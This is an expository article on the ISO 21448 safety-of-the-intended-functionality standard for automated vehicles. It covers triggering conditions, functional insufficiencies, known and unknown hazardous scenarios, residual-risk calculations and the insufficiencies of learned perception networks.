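# Known and unknown triggering conditions in the safety of the intended functionality of machine-learning systems

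## How a system with no fault can cause harm

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the part of road-vehicle safety engineering that deals with harm from systems in which nothing has broken. A self-driving car, or one that assists its driver, can have a sound camera, a sound computer and bug-free software and still hit something because it met a situation that its designers did not foresee or its technology could not handle. The International Organization for Standardization's standard for the field is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It calls a circumstance that sets off such harm a *triggering condition*. Developers find some triggering conditions before a vehicle goes on sale, but others stay unknown until vehicles encounter them in traffic. Much of the work in SOTIF goes into finding those earlier or estimating how much risk they carry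 while they remain unknown.

*EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026) cites two crashes as SOTIF accidents. In one, an automated vehicle hit an overturned white truck. In the other, a highly automated vehicle failed to avoid a cyclist who was crossing illegally. The paper attributes both crashes to algorithms that had learned from data covering too few situations. If that is right, both crashes could have happened without any part of either vehicle malfunctioning.

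### Faults and insufficiencies

The standard for functional safety, the older branch of vehicle safety, is ISO 26262, published in 2011 and revised in 2018. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) confines the subject to hazards from the malfunctioning behaviour of electrical and electronic systems. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) applies the terms *fault*, *error* and *failure* to the sensors of automated cars. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail, such as a loss of power in the laser of a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with light pulses). The fault may produce an error, which is a discrepancy between a measured value and the correct one. The error may lead to a failure, in which the part no longer does its job. Some failures are random, as when a component wears out. Others are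 systematic, meaning that a mistake in design or production causes them whenever the same circumstances recur. Engineers give the parts concerned an integrity level from A to D according to the risk, and the level determines how strict the countermeasures have to be.

The introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) states that the ISO 26262 series assumes that the intended functionality is safe and deals with departures from it. The next edition of ISO 26262 seems likely to take the same approach. The draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which went to ballot on 14 October 2026, excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems from its scope.

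The assumption is reasonable for an airbag. An engineer can specify the deceleration at which the bag should fire and test the device against that, so ISO 21448 excludes airbags and stability control, which have well-trusted methods of testing. But according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft that preceded the standard, SOTIF could become relevant even to an airbag if it relied on sensors that monitor the road and the cabin. The device would then depend on a correct reading of its surroundings, and nobody can specify in advance everything that a camera may capture. ISO names three ways in which such a system can behave dangerously without any fault: it may be unable to perceive its environment correctly, it may lack robustness when the sensor input or the surroundings vary, or its decisions may differ from what people expect. ISO adds that these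 matter particularly where the system uses machine learning.

Possenti and colleagues assign damaged hardware, lost calibration and software errors to ISO 26262, and environmental interference to ISO 21448. Under this division, a camera knocked out of alignment has a fault but a camera in thick fog does not, even though its pictures may be worse. The two kinds of problem can also act together. Much of the literature on perception calls both of them faults, so readers who know the standards have to check which sense an author means.

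ISO concedes that an insufficiency could be read as a design mistake, and therefore as a systematic fault, but answers that the measures against insufficiencies differ from those in ISO 26262 and complement them. This answer is more about how the work is divided than about what counts as a fault, but there is a good reason for the division. Engineers find bugs by comparing a program with its specification. That comparison won't reveal a problem if the specification is incomplete, or if the program does all that the technology permits and this is not enough.

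A low rating under ISO 26262 does not show that a part is safe. The standard has a class below level A, called QM, for parts that need only ordinary quality management. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that a perception module in this class may still create a hazard by failing to identify objects on the road under specific conditions, even when no hardware has failed.

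ISO 21448 covers the insufficiencies of algorithms based on artificial intelligence, but only in functions whose safety depends on situational awareness derived from complex sensors and processing. A component that learns from data can therefore fall outside the standard. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes a learned component that estimates a battery's charge. The paper applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, but not ISO 21448, because the system has no complex sensors.

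### Learned perception

The perception software of an automated vehicle is usually a *neural network*, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers collect *training data*, for instance many thousands of pictures in which people have marked the cars, and an automatic procedure adjusts the values until the network's output agrees well with the marks. Nobody writes a rule for recognising a car. On the road, the network has to process pictures that were not in the training data. It may report an object that does not exist (a *false positive*) or miss one that does (a *false negative*).

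*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) describes a detector that takes lidar points and outputs a three-dimensional box for every car it recognises. The motion planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, acts on these boxes. A box with no car in it can make the vehicle brake or steer unnecessarily. A box in the wrong place also misleads the planner, so Patel and Jung count a detection as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the space that the two boxes cover together. Developers can remove false boxes by discarding detections about which the network is uncertain, but this also removes some correct boxes, leaving the planner without information about those cars.

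*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) attributes network errors to biased or incomplete training data. Such data may lead to poor generalisation, where the network reacts unpredictably to new inputs, or poor robustness, where it treats two similar inputs differently. Neither requires a fault in the sense of ISO 26262, because the network is computing the function it learned, even though that function is wrong for the input.

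### The terms of the standard

In ISO 21448, a *scene* is a snapshot of the road and its surroundings, everything that moves, the state of the people and vehicles involved, and the relations among them. A car at 70 km/h on a wet forest road, with a leaning tree ahead, is a scene. A *scenario* is a sequence of scenes, with the actions and events that lead from one to the next and the goals and values of the driving function. If the tree falls across the road 50 metres ahead and the car brakes, that is a scenario. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions under which a driving system is specified to work, for example motorways in daylight at up to 60 km/h.

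A *functional insufficiency* is either an *insufficiency of specification* or a *performance insufficiency*. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, often an incomplete one, that contributes to hazardous behaviour under some triggering condition. In ISO's example, the specification for adaptive cruise control, which follows the car in front, does not fully define the distance to keep, so the car follows too closely, and better hardware would not fix this. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability that contributes in the same way, such as a sensor's limited range, which a better specification would not extend. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the two as incomplete requirements and technical limitations, and places both generally beyond the scope of ISO 26262.

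A performance insufficiency and an insufficiency of specification can both be present in the same traffic scenario. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, imagine an automated vehicle behind a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The automated vehicle does not increase its distance because its sensors can observe the load of a vehicle ahead only to a limited degree. This is a performance insufficiency, and the ice on the roof triggers it. When a plate falls, it triggers an insufficiency of specification, because the evasive manoeuvre for falling loads is inadequately specified. The example also shows that hazardous behaviour can be a failure to act, such as not increasing the distance.

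An insufficiency may belong to the vehicle's function as a whole or to one element of the system. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) divides a driving system into the usual elements that sense, plan and act, and studies only the planning element. In the truck example, the sensors have one insufficiency and the planner has the other.

### From triggering condition to harm

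The standard's causal chain starts with a triggering condition, a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a reaction of the system. The condition activates a functional insufficiency. If the insufficiency belongs to one element, it first produces an *output insufficiency*, an inadequate output of that element. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a model of how such errors spread through a system, gives the example of a false negative from an object detector. The output insufficiency, alone or together with those of other elements, contributes to *hazardous behaviour* of the whole vehicle. This behaviour causes a *hazard*, a potential source of harm. Harm follows only if the scenario contains conditions in which the hazard can hurt somebody and the people involved cannot control the situation in time. *Harm* means injury to people or damage to their health and, as Putze and colleagues note, does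 not include damage to property.

ISO illustrates the triggering condition with automatic emergency braking, a function that brakes when it detects an imminent collision. On a highway, the system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes at "X g for Y seconds". In ISO's wording, the triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the misidentification, while the braking system has the performance insufficiency, such as low accuracy of perception or a misclassification by the algorithm. The sign alone does not explain the braking, since the same car will have passed many other signs without braking. Something was different about this one, perhaps a bend that put the sign straight ahead or a low sun behind it.

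The separation matters in practice because a developer can estimate how often the condition occurs from traffic data alone, and can then work on the insufficiency, which is part of the system. If the insufficiency can't be repaired, the developer can restrict the function so that the vehicle no longer meets the condition while the function is active. Whether a condition is triggering also depends on the system. A bend with a sign in it may trigger unsafe behaviour in one make of car but not in another, so ISO calls it a *potential* triggering condition until somebody has established the effect. Patel and Jung, for example, treat rain and far distance as potential triggering conditions for their lidar detector.

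In the rest of the chain, the output insufficiency is the report of a vehicle that does not exist, the hazardous behaviour is the braking, and the hazard is a car that slows sharply in moving traffic. If another car is close behind and its driver cannot stop, the harm is an injury from the collision. The same braking on an empty road would have hurt nobody.

Putze and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center traced how ISO's terms depend on one another. They found that ISO defines the hazard, the triggering condition and both kinds of insufficiency by reference to hazardous behaviour, but never defines hazardous behaviour itself. Defining it by its causes or consequences would be circular. They instead take harm as given, define a hazard as any potential source of harm, and define hazardous behaviour as behaviour of the function that can lead to a hazard. This removes the circularity but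 does not settle whether slight, unnecessary braking is hazardous, which anyone counting hazardous events needs to know. ISO gives no values for X and Y in its example, and allows developers to set such physical limits themselves as part of an acceptance criterion, the level of risk that they will count as not unreasonable.

ISO also distinguishes a *single-point* functional insufficiency of an element, which leads directly to hazardous behaviour once a triggering condition activates it, from a *multiple-point* one, which does so only in conjunction with insufficiencies of other elements. The same weakness can be either, depending on the architecture. If an emergency brake relies on a camera alone, the camera's tendency to mistake signs for vehicles is a single-point insufficiency. If the system brakes only when a radar also detects a vehicle, the same tendency becomes part of a multiple-point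 insufficiency, because the radar has to be wrong as well. However, the system then fails to brake for any vehicle that either sensor misses, so for false negatives the camera's weakness is still a single-point insufficiency, and the radar adds another.

### Misuse by drivers and passengers

ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use of a vehicle in a way the manufacturer did not intend, and classifies it by its place in the causal chain. *Direct* misuse can bring about the hazardous behaviour. For example, a driver switches on a function made for highways in a city street, and the car does not react to a stop sign. Because the misuse helps start the causal chain, it counts as a potential triggering condition, or as part of one if other circumstances are also needed.

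*Indirect* misuse cannot be a triggering condition, because it contributes only to the consequences of hazardous behaviour and not to the behaviour itself. ISO's example is a driver who falls asleep while using a Level 2 highway assistant, which steers and controls the speed but needs a human to watch it continuously. The assistant steers as well as it did before, but the driver can no longer correct it. Similarly, a passenger who unbuckles the seat belt does not affect the driving but will suffer a worse injury in a crash.

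A system can also contribute to harm by failing to notice misuse. Suppose a car has a camera that checks whether the driver is attentive. According to ISO, harm then requires three things to coincide: the driver is inattentive, one triggering condition leads the car onto a wrong path, and a second prevents the camera from detecting the inattention. The second could be sunglasses. The camera's weakness is itself a functional insufficiency, which is why ISO's definitions of insufficiency and triggering condition cover both hazardous behaviour and an inability to prevent or detect and mitigate foreseeable indirect misuse. The standard does not cover deliberate trickery, and the 2021 draft gives the example of a driver who fits a substitute hand to the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for a real one.

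### From specification to second edition

Work on ISO 21448 began in 2016, according to Putze and colleagues. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) came first, as a 54-page publicly available specification. Its summary defined SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies or from foreseeable misuse. ISO members voted on a draft standard between January and April 2021, and the full 181-page standard followed in June 2022. The 2022 definition mentions only functional insufficiencies, and misuse is now part of the causal chain. The 2022 text also extended the scope to all levels of driving automation, clarified the hazard model and added a clause on the time after release. Some terms changed after the 2021 draft, which uses "performance limitation" for what is now called a "performance insufficiency". Papers from those years often use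 the older phrase.

The standard has some legal weight. UN Regulation No. 157, on the approval of automated lane keeping systems, requires auditors and assessors to be competent in ISO 21448. Putze and colleagues interpret Germany's ordinance on autonomous driving to mean that compliance with ISO 21448 is enough for a safety assessment to count as state of the art.

A second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* is in preparation. Work on it began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN. The new edition entered the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, and ISO had announced no later stage by early December 2026. The project's scope statement repeats that of the 2022 edition, so developers still work to the 2022 text for now.

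### The loop of activities

Clauses 5 to 13 of the standard describe the work as a loop. Developers first specify the function and design the system (clause 5). They identify the hazards, evaluate the risk and set acceptance criteria (clause 6), then look for potential functional insufficiencies and potential triggering conditions and judge whether the system's response to them is acceptable (clause 7). If it is not, they improve the system, restrict the function, hand authority back to the driver or take measures against misuse (clause 8), then update the specification and start again. Once the analysis shows no need for further changes, they plan the verification and validation (clause 9). They test the sensing, the planning, the actuation and the integrated system in known scenarios (clause 10), and estimate the remaining risk from hazardous scenarios nobody has identified (clause 11).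 This division is based on ISO's sorting of scenarios into four areas, by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers use the evidence from these steps to recommend for or against release (clause 12). After release they monitor the vehicles in traffic (clause 13), and may return to the specification if they discover a triggering condition there.

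## Known and unknown, hazardous and harmless scenarios

ISO 21448 divides the scenarios that a driving function may meet into four areas, by whether the developer has identified them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

ISO (2019), the specification that preceded the standard, has the same areas but uses the words "safe" and "unsafe". For automatic emergency braking, a stationary car on a straight, dry road belongs to area 1 if the system has reliably braked for it in tests. The road sign that the system mistakes for a vehicle belongs to area 2 once engineers have reproduced the mistake. An unusual trailer that no test has included belongs to area 4 if the system would brake correctly for it. Developers can recognise area 3 scenarios for their own system only in retrospect, because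 identifying a scenario and its effect moves it to area 2.

The area is not a property of the traffic alone. It also depends on the system, the developer and the date.

### Movement between the areas

Analysis and exploration move scenarios from area 3 to area 2. An engineer may work out from the design that a certain sight will cause a perception error in the camera system, or a test vehicle may encounter that sight on the road. In 2019, ISO asked developers to minimise area 3 "as much as possible with an acceptable level of effort", so it did not expect them to eliminate it entirely.

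Developers move a scenario from area 2 to area 1 by modifying the function or restricting its use. A restriction leaves the weakness in place, so it works only if the car can detect which kind of road it is on.

Before an engineer runs a new scenario, nobody knows whether it lies in area 3 or area 4. If the car behaves well, the scenario moves from area 4 to area 1. Otherwise, it moves from area 3 to area 2. The 2019 specification mentions area 4 only for completeness and makes no further use of it. This seems a little hasty, since most uneventful test driving consists of scenarios from areas 1 and 4, and developers rely on this driving to infer how rare area 3 scenarios are.

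Scenarios can also move from harmless to hazardous. Requiring a radar to confirm every vehicle, for example, reduces false braking, but the car no longer brakes correctly in some scenarios where it used to, which moves them from area 1 to area 2 or area 3. Changes outside the car can have the same effect. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) points out that, under the 2022 standard, a developer may have to reconsider the risk evaluation after release if traffic rules or environmental conditions change.

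### Risk as a sum over scenarios

The 2019 specification suggested picturing the size of each area as the proportion of scenarios in it, and asked for an argument that areas 2 and 3 were "sufficiently small". The 2022 standard is more careful to separate size from risk. As Reichenbächer and colleagues summarise it, an area's size represents only the number of scenarios, while their risk also depends on how probable they are and how severe the harm is.

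A simple model makes the difference precise. Let e(s) be the exposure to a scenario s, meaning how often it occurs per hour of driving. Let h(s) be 1 if the system behaves hazardously in s and 0 if it does not. Let v(s) be the harm to expect when it does, allowing for the chance that nobody is nearby or that a driver recovers control. Finally, let K be the set of scenarios that the developer knows. The residual risk R is then

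R = Σ e(s) · h(s) · v(s) over all s in K + Σ e(s) · h(s) · v(s) over all s outside K.

The first sum is the risk from area 2 and the second is the risk from area 3. Areas 1 and 4 add nothing because h(s) is 0 there. Strictly, the sums should be integrals because speeds and distances vary continuously, but the argument is the same. The French transport directorate DGITM uses a similar formula in *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2022), where the sum of frequency times severity over all hazards must not exceed a reference value.

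Suppose an emergency braking system brakes unnecessarily in 241 separate scenarios. One, a sign on a bend in low sun, is known and occurs 50 times per million hours. Another 200 are known but rare and occur 0.05 times each, or 10 times in total. The remaining 40 are unknown and occur 0.5 times each, or 20 times in total. Every unnecessary braking carries the same expected harm.

| Step taken | Hazardous scenarios left | Hazardous events per million hours |
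|---|---|---|
| None | 241 | 80 |
| Repair the 200 rare known scenarios | 41 | 70 |
| Repair the one common scenario | 240 | 30 |
| Discover 10 unknown scenarios, repair none | 241 | 80 |

Repairing the rare scenarios removes 83% of the hazardous scenarios but only an eighth of the risk, while repairing the common one removes five eighths of the risk and barely changes the count. The areas should therefore be read as exposure, weighted by severity, rather than as numbers of scenarios. If each rare scenario caused ten times the usual harm, perhaps because a motorcyclist was close behind, the 200 together would count as much as 100 ordinary events and should be repaired first.

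The last row shows that discovering scenarios does not by itself make the car safer. Ten scenarios move from area 3 to area 2, which shifts 5 events per million hours between the areas, but the total stays at 80 until somebody changes the function.

Measures of coverage can have the same problem as counts. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) defines a scenario space by a range for each continuous parameter and a list of values for each discrete one. The volume of the space is the product of the lengths of the ranges and the numbers of values, and coverage is complete when the whole volume has been verified. This measure is useful for proofs, because a proof that holds throughout the space holds however often each scenario occurs. It can mislead when coverage is partial, because a developer who has verified 99% of the volume may have left out the 1%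 where most driving happens.

A low total is not enough for acceptance either. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, distinguish the *microscopic risk* in a single scene or scenario from the *macroscopic risk*, the average that a technology imposes on society. R is a macroscopic risk, so a system could have a low R and still be dangerous to wheelchair users, whom it seldom meets. Clause 7 of the standard guards against this by also requiring that no known scenario could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users. Similarly, DGITM argues that tests of compliance with traffic law should use specific scenarios regardless of their frequency, because a purely weighted calculation would imply accepting some probability of breaking the rules. Both safeguards apply only to scenarios that somebody has thought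 of, so neither covers area 3.

### The criticism by Putze and colleagues

The standard has a more limited calculation in place of the formula for R. It appears in Annex C.2, which is informative and therefore not binding. In 2023, Putze and colleagues examined this calculation and the clauses it is based on.

Putze and colleagues found further gaps in the terms that any calculation would depend on. The standard takes its definition of exposure from ISO 26262. That definition refers to a "failure mode", although in SOTIF nothing has failed. The standard's diagrams add another factor, the *occurrence* of triggering conditions, which has no formal definition. "Hazardous event" can be read in two ways, only one of which confines the event to a point in time. Putze and colleagues propose a definition for each term. They also want controllability, the ability to avoid harm by reacting in time,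 to include reactions by the system itself, because a highly automated car may have no driver ready to react.

Clause 6 of ISO 21448 leaves exposure out of the initial risk evaluation and requires only a judgement of whether severity and controllability are each zero. Putze and colleagues regard this as a step backwards from ISO 26262, which grades all three, and find no rationale for it. They also observe that clauses 6, 7 and 9 don't require developers to quantify risk, even though most of the example acceptance criteria are quantitative. A developer who adopts a criterion such as a maximum probability of harm per hour will have to quantify the residual risk anyway.

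Annex C.2 starts from an accepted rate of harm, A, and factorises it:

A = R(HB) · P(E | HB) · P(C | E) · P(S | C).

R(HB) is the rate of hazardous behaviour. The other factors are the probabilities that the situation allows harm, that the people involved cannot control it, and that the harm is severe. The developer solves for R(HB). If the accepted rate is one injury in 100 million hours and each of the three probabilities is 0.1, the system may behave hazardously once in 100,000 hours. The developer then works out how much test driving would support that figure.

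Putze and colleagues find three mistakes in the formula. Its conditional probabilities are incomplete, because the chance of severe harm may depend on the hazardous behaviour and the situation as well as on the loss of control. It covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same harm. It also assumes that the three probabilities are known from field data and do not depend on the system. In their example of the truck with ice on its roof, the probability of having a truck ahead rises if the automated car tends to use highways or may operate only behind another vehicle.

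They propose to follow the causal chain and add up its branches. With T for a triggering condition, B for a hazardous behaviour, E for a hazardous event and H for the harm, the bound is

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B | T) · P(E | B, T) · P(H | E, B, T),

where the sum runs over all identified combinations of T, B and E that can lead to H. In the truck example there are two. The car may keep too short a distance behind the icy roof, or it may swerve badly when a plate falls, and either can end with ice hitting the car. A developer who used the annex separately for each could grant each the whole accepted rate and end up with twice the accepted risk. This can easily happen in practice. Betschinske and colleagues base their reference calculation for emergency braking on the same annex and carry out the steps separately for each hazardous behaviour. This is sound if the behaviours lead to different harms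 or if the developer divides the accepted rate among them.

The sum can be too high because it counts a collision involving both branches twice. Putze and colleagues note that subtracting the overlaps would make the bound more accurate but would require more validation. They also do not specify how to obtain the probabilities, each of which depends on the system and needs its own justification.

A more serious limit for the present subject is their stated assumption that harm arises only through identified combinations. Their bound is therefore a refined version of the first sum in R, which covers area 2. Without the assumption, the bound needs another term for harm that arises in any other way. For example, before anybody thought of ice on truck roofs, a developer would have calculated a lower bound even though the danger was just as great.

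### Senses of "unknown"

A scenario can be unknown in several ways, and each calls for different work.

The triggering condition itself may be missing from every list. Guidance from the University of York on automated driving in an open context counts as unknown both phenomena that nobody can predict and phenomena that people are aware of without realising that they influence the vehicle. The second kind is probably more common, since engineers are already familiar with phenomena such as low sun and wet asphalt. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) infers missing conditions from perception errors. If the errors deviate statistically from what the listed conditions would explain, the method attributes the deviation to a new triggering condition, which an engineer still has to identify.

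Sometimes the individual conditions are known and only their combination is unknown. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* describes a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for curved roads. Neither an empty curve nor a slower vehicle on a straight road causes a problem, but a slower vehicle ahead on a curve triggers the insufficiency because the radar detects it late. ISO's definition of a triggering condition allows for such combinations, including conditions that arise gradually.

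A developer may know that a condition matters without knowing at what value. Snow, for example, is an obvious potential triggering condition, but the developer may not know how much of it a camera tolerates. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) describes a database that divides environmental conditions into categories such as weather, weather into types such as snow, and snow into light, medium and heavy. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes tests that compare the function with and without a potential triggering condition, such as reduced visibility or friction, to find the threshold at which the output changes. The scenario is harmless below the threshold and hazardous above it, so a single entry in a list of potential triggering conditions can include scenarios in both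 area 1 and area 2.

Exposure can be unknown even when the scenario and its effect are fully understood. The scenario is then in area 2, but nobody can say how much it adds to R. Traffic also changes, and *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of learned components, cites a survey reporting that risk assessment methods still do not handle uncertain or evolving conditions of use well. A developer also cannot simply multiply the frequencies of separate conditions, because the conditions may be dependent. Suppose that low sun accounts for 5% of driving time and that another car follows closely 20% of the time. If the two were independent, they would coincide 1% of the time. But the sun is low during the winter rush hour, and if another car follows closely for 40% of the driving time in low sun, they coincide 2% of the time. Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that the standard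 requires developers to account for this dependence if they use exposure to argue for a lower risk.

Finally, the insufficiency may be unknown. ISO notes that insufficiencies of specification and performance insufficiencies can be known or unknown at a given point in a system's life. A test team may reproduce the braking at one sign without knowing whether its shape, its colour or glare is the cause. The team can then block the function on that stretch of road, which moves one scenario from area 2 to area 1. Other signs with the same effect stay in area 3 until the team finds the cause.

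The four areas do not distinguish between these cases. A scenario in area 2 may have an unknown exposure and an unknown cause, so developers who report only that it is "known" leave out most of the information needed to fix the problem.

### Known to whom

The set K in the formula depends on whose knowledge is counted, which the standard's areas do not specify. A camera supplier may know that its product loses contrast in low sun without knowing what a particular car will do as a result. The car manufacturer may know that its car brakes whenever the camera reports a vehicle, but not that low sun can cause a false report. Each knows only part of the causal chain, so the hazardous scenario remains unknown to both.

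For this reason, the 2019 specification expected the manufacturer and suppliers at every tier to cooperate in discovering limitations, and allowed them to divide the work in a formal agreement. The 2022 ISO standard has subclauses on distributed development and on elements developed out of context, meaning without a particular vehicle in mind. These elements are difficult because their suppliers can list output insufficiencies but cannot know which will be hazardous.

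Other companies may also know the scenario. DGITM compares scenarios from a developer's own analysis with scenarios from outside sources, such as accident data, regulations and shared databases. The developer's own scenarios fit the system well but carry a risk of "myopia". Outside scenarios are more varied, but someone has to filter out those the vehicle cannot encounter. A shared database can describe a scenario, but another company won't know whether it is hazardous for its own car until it tests it.

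*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts a scenario as known if it comes from real-world observation, an existing database or expert design. This definition is reasonable for classifying scenario generation methods, but it considers only whether the scenario has been described. A scenario can be in a database without anyone having run a given system through it. If the system would behave hazardously in that scenario, the scenario belongs to area 3 (unknown and hazardous) for the system's developer, who does not know the outcome.

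For estimating residual risk, K should contain what the manufacturer knows, because the manufacturer has to argue that the risk is acceptable. But the manufacturer can also be responsible for scenarios it does not know. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 on automated driving systems requires scenarios that cover "reasonably foreseeable" critical situations, so a manufacturer that failed to check a public accident database could be unaware of a scenario it should have known.

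### How finely to describe a scenario

Suppose a developer has tested the car in snow on straight roads and at junctions in dry weather. A snowy junction is known if each of its conditions only has to have appeared in some test, but unknown if the conditions have to have appeared together. The objection is that the boundary between known and unknown then depends on the terms the developer uses to describe scenarios, not on the road.

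*Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) sets out the usual levels of scenario description. A *functional* scenario is in ordinary language, a *logical* scenario gives a range for each parameter, and a *concrete* scenario fixes every value. In *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes*, Putze, de Graaff and colleagues (2026) define a *scenario class* as a set of concrete scenarios obtained by abstracting from certain characteristics. "Heavy rain" and "left turn at an unsignalised intersection" are both scenario classes. The number of classes has to be finite and manageable, but each class usually contains infinitely many concrete scenarios.

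The word "known" becomes useless when scenarios are described too broadly or too specifically. With a single class called "driving", everything is known after the first test, while with fully concrete scenarios almost nothing is, because no two moments in traffic are exactly alike. Between these extremes, the number of classes grows quickly as conditions are added. For example, 20 conditions that may each be present or absent give 1,048,576 combinations. The University of York's *Defining operating scenarios* recommends descriptions simple enough to permit coverage but detailed enough to include the characteristics important to the hazard analysis. This is sensible, but a developer cannot always tell in advance which characteristics are important.

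A coarse category can raise a scenario database's measured coverage without any further driving or any new knowledge of how the cars behave. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) used ten scenario categories and measured how much of the recorded driving time fell into at least one of them. Adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" (the ego vehicle is the one under study) would have raised this coverage to 100%. The paper cautions that finding out whether important categories are missing takes further investigation. *Navigating Dimensionality through State Machines in Automotive System Validation* (2024) describes a related approach that treats the search for untested scenario types as a coupon collector's problem, the puzzle of how many packets a collector must buy to own every coupon. In one variation the number of coupons is unknown. The problem is harder for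 traffic, because the number of types depends on who writes the descriptions.

So the objection defeats any claim that area 3 has shrunk because fewer classes remain untested, but it doesn't affect the formula for R. The total is a sum over concrete scenarios, and regrouping them changes only how it is split between the two sums, not how often the scenarios occur or what the car does in them. A developer who declares snowy junctions known moves their risk from the second sum to the first and then has to state how large it is. The developer can't get that number from separate tests of snow and junctions without an argument that the two do not interact, and the radar on the curved road shows how such an argument can fail.

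One remedy is to replace the yes-or-no indicator h for a class with the share of its exposure in which the car behaves hazardously. A known class, such as snowy junctions, can then be described as hazardous in 2% of encounters, even if nobody knows which 2%. Estimating this share requires tests from inside the class. A regular grid of parameter values may not be enough, since *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis* cites work in which grids missed scenarios more critical than those simulated. Putze, de Graaff and colleagues instead measure how diverse a collection of concrete scenarios is, using distances between the paths of the road users. Their study holds the road and the weather fixed and varies only the movements, so a collection could score highly even if every test took place in dry weather. A diverse collection also contains a higher proportion of unusual movements than real traffic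 does, which helps developers find hazardous cases but distorts an estimate of their share unless each case is weighted by its exposure.

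## Triggering conditions of learned components

A developer can sort scenarios into categories such as "snowy junctions" but cannot make a neural network use the same categories. The network may work at most snowy junctions but fail at a few for a reason nobody has listed. ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, defines an AI model as one that makes inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) finds this definition more useful than those in the EU's AI Act and several other standards, which are broad enough to include complex systems of hand-written rules.

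### Specification by example

Nobody writes a learned detector's rules by hand, so its specification consists of both the written requirement and the labelled training images. Suppose a developer wants a detector for everything the car could hit, and trains it on images in which cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians are labelled but deer are not. The written requirement covers deer, but the network has not been trained to report them.

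The training examples may even teach the network to ignore deer. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, a safety case for an experimental pedestrian-braking system, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) point out that the parts of a training picture outside the marked boxes serve as negative examples. If a few hundred pictures contain unmarked deer, the network learns to treat them as background.

It is hard to predict what the network will do when a deer steps onto the road. It may report nothing, report a cyclist, or alternate between the two. It may also detect a standing deer but stop detecting it when it lowers its head. Unlike a radar, whose data sheet gives its range, the network has no document that gives its limits with deer. The developer has to test with deer or notice that the data contain none, which is easy to overlook. In ISO's terms, the gap is an insufficiency of specification if the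 list of object classes left out animals, and a performance insufficiency if the list included them but the training data held too few examples.

Suppose the developer now adds 5,000 pictures with marked deer and trains the network again. This can change any of the network's adjustable values, including those that helped it detect cyclists. The developer runs both versions on the same 10,000 test scenes. The old version fails in 200 scenes and the new one in 150, and 90 of these scenes are common to both. Retraining has therefore fixed 110 failures and introduced 60 new ones. In the new failures, the network might report bushes as deer or miss distant cyclists that it previously detected.

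The total has fallen by a quarter, but 60 scenes have moved from area 1 (known and not hazardous) to area 2 (known and hazardous), assuming that each failure would lead to hazardous behaviour. Some scenarios outside the test set have probably also moved, unnoticed, from area 4 to area 3. A list of triggering conditions is therefore valid only for one version of a network, and developers should compare versions scene by scene as well as by their totals. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, ISO/PAS 8800 requires a new approval for any modified AI system before it goes back into operation.

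### From root cause to hazardous behaviour

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle-level work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and adds a causal model of where the functional insufficiencies of an AI system come from. Developers use the model to derive safety requirements and measures that reduce the risk.

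The causal chain in ISO 21448 includes insufficiencies but not their root causes. The newer model classifies these causes and separately classifies the resulting errors by their effect on safety. The table traces a missed stop sign from root cause to vehicle behaviour, with a countermeasure for each stage.

| Stage | Example | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Root cause | The training data contain too few pictures of heavy rain | Collect or generate more |
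| Functional insufficiency | The network detects signs poorly in heavy rain | Retrain it or choose another network |
| AI error | On a rainy approach, the network reports no sign in a picture | Reject pictures of poor quality |
| Output insufficiency of the AI system | The sign is missing from the list of objects for too long | Check against a map |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car does not brake for the junction | Drive more slowly in rain |

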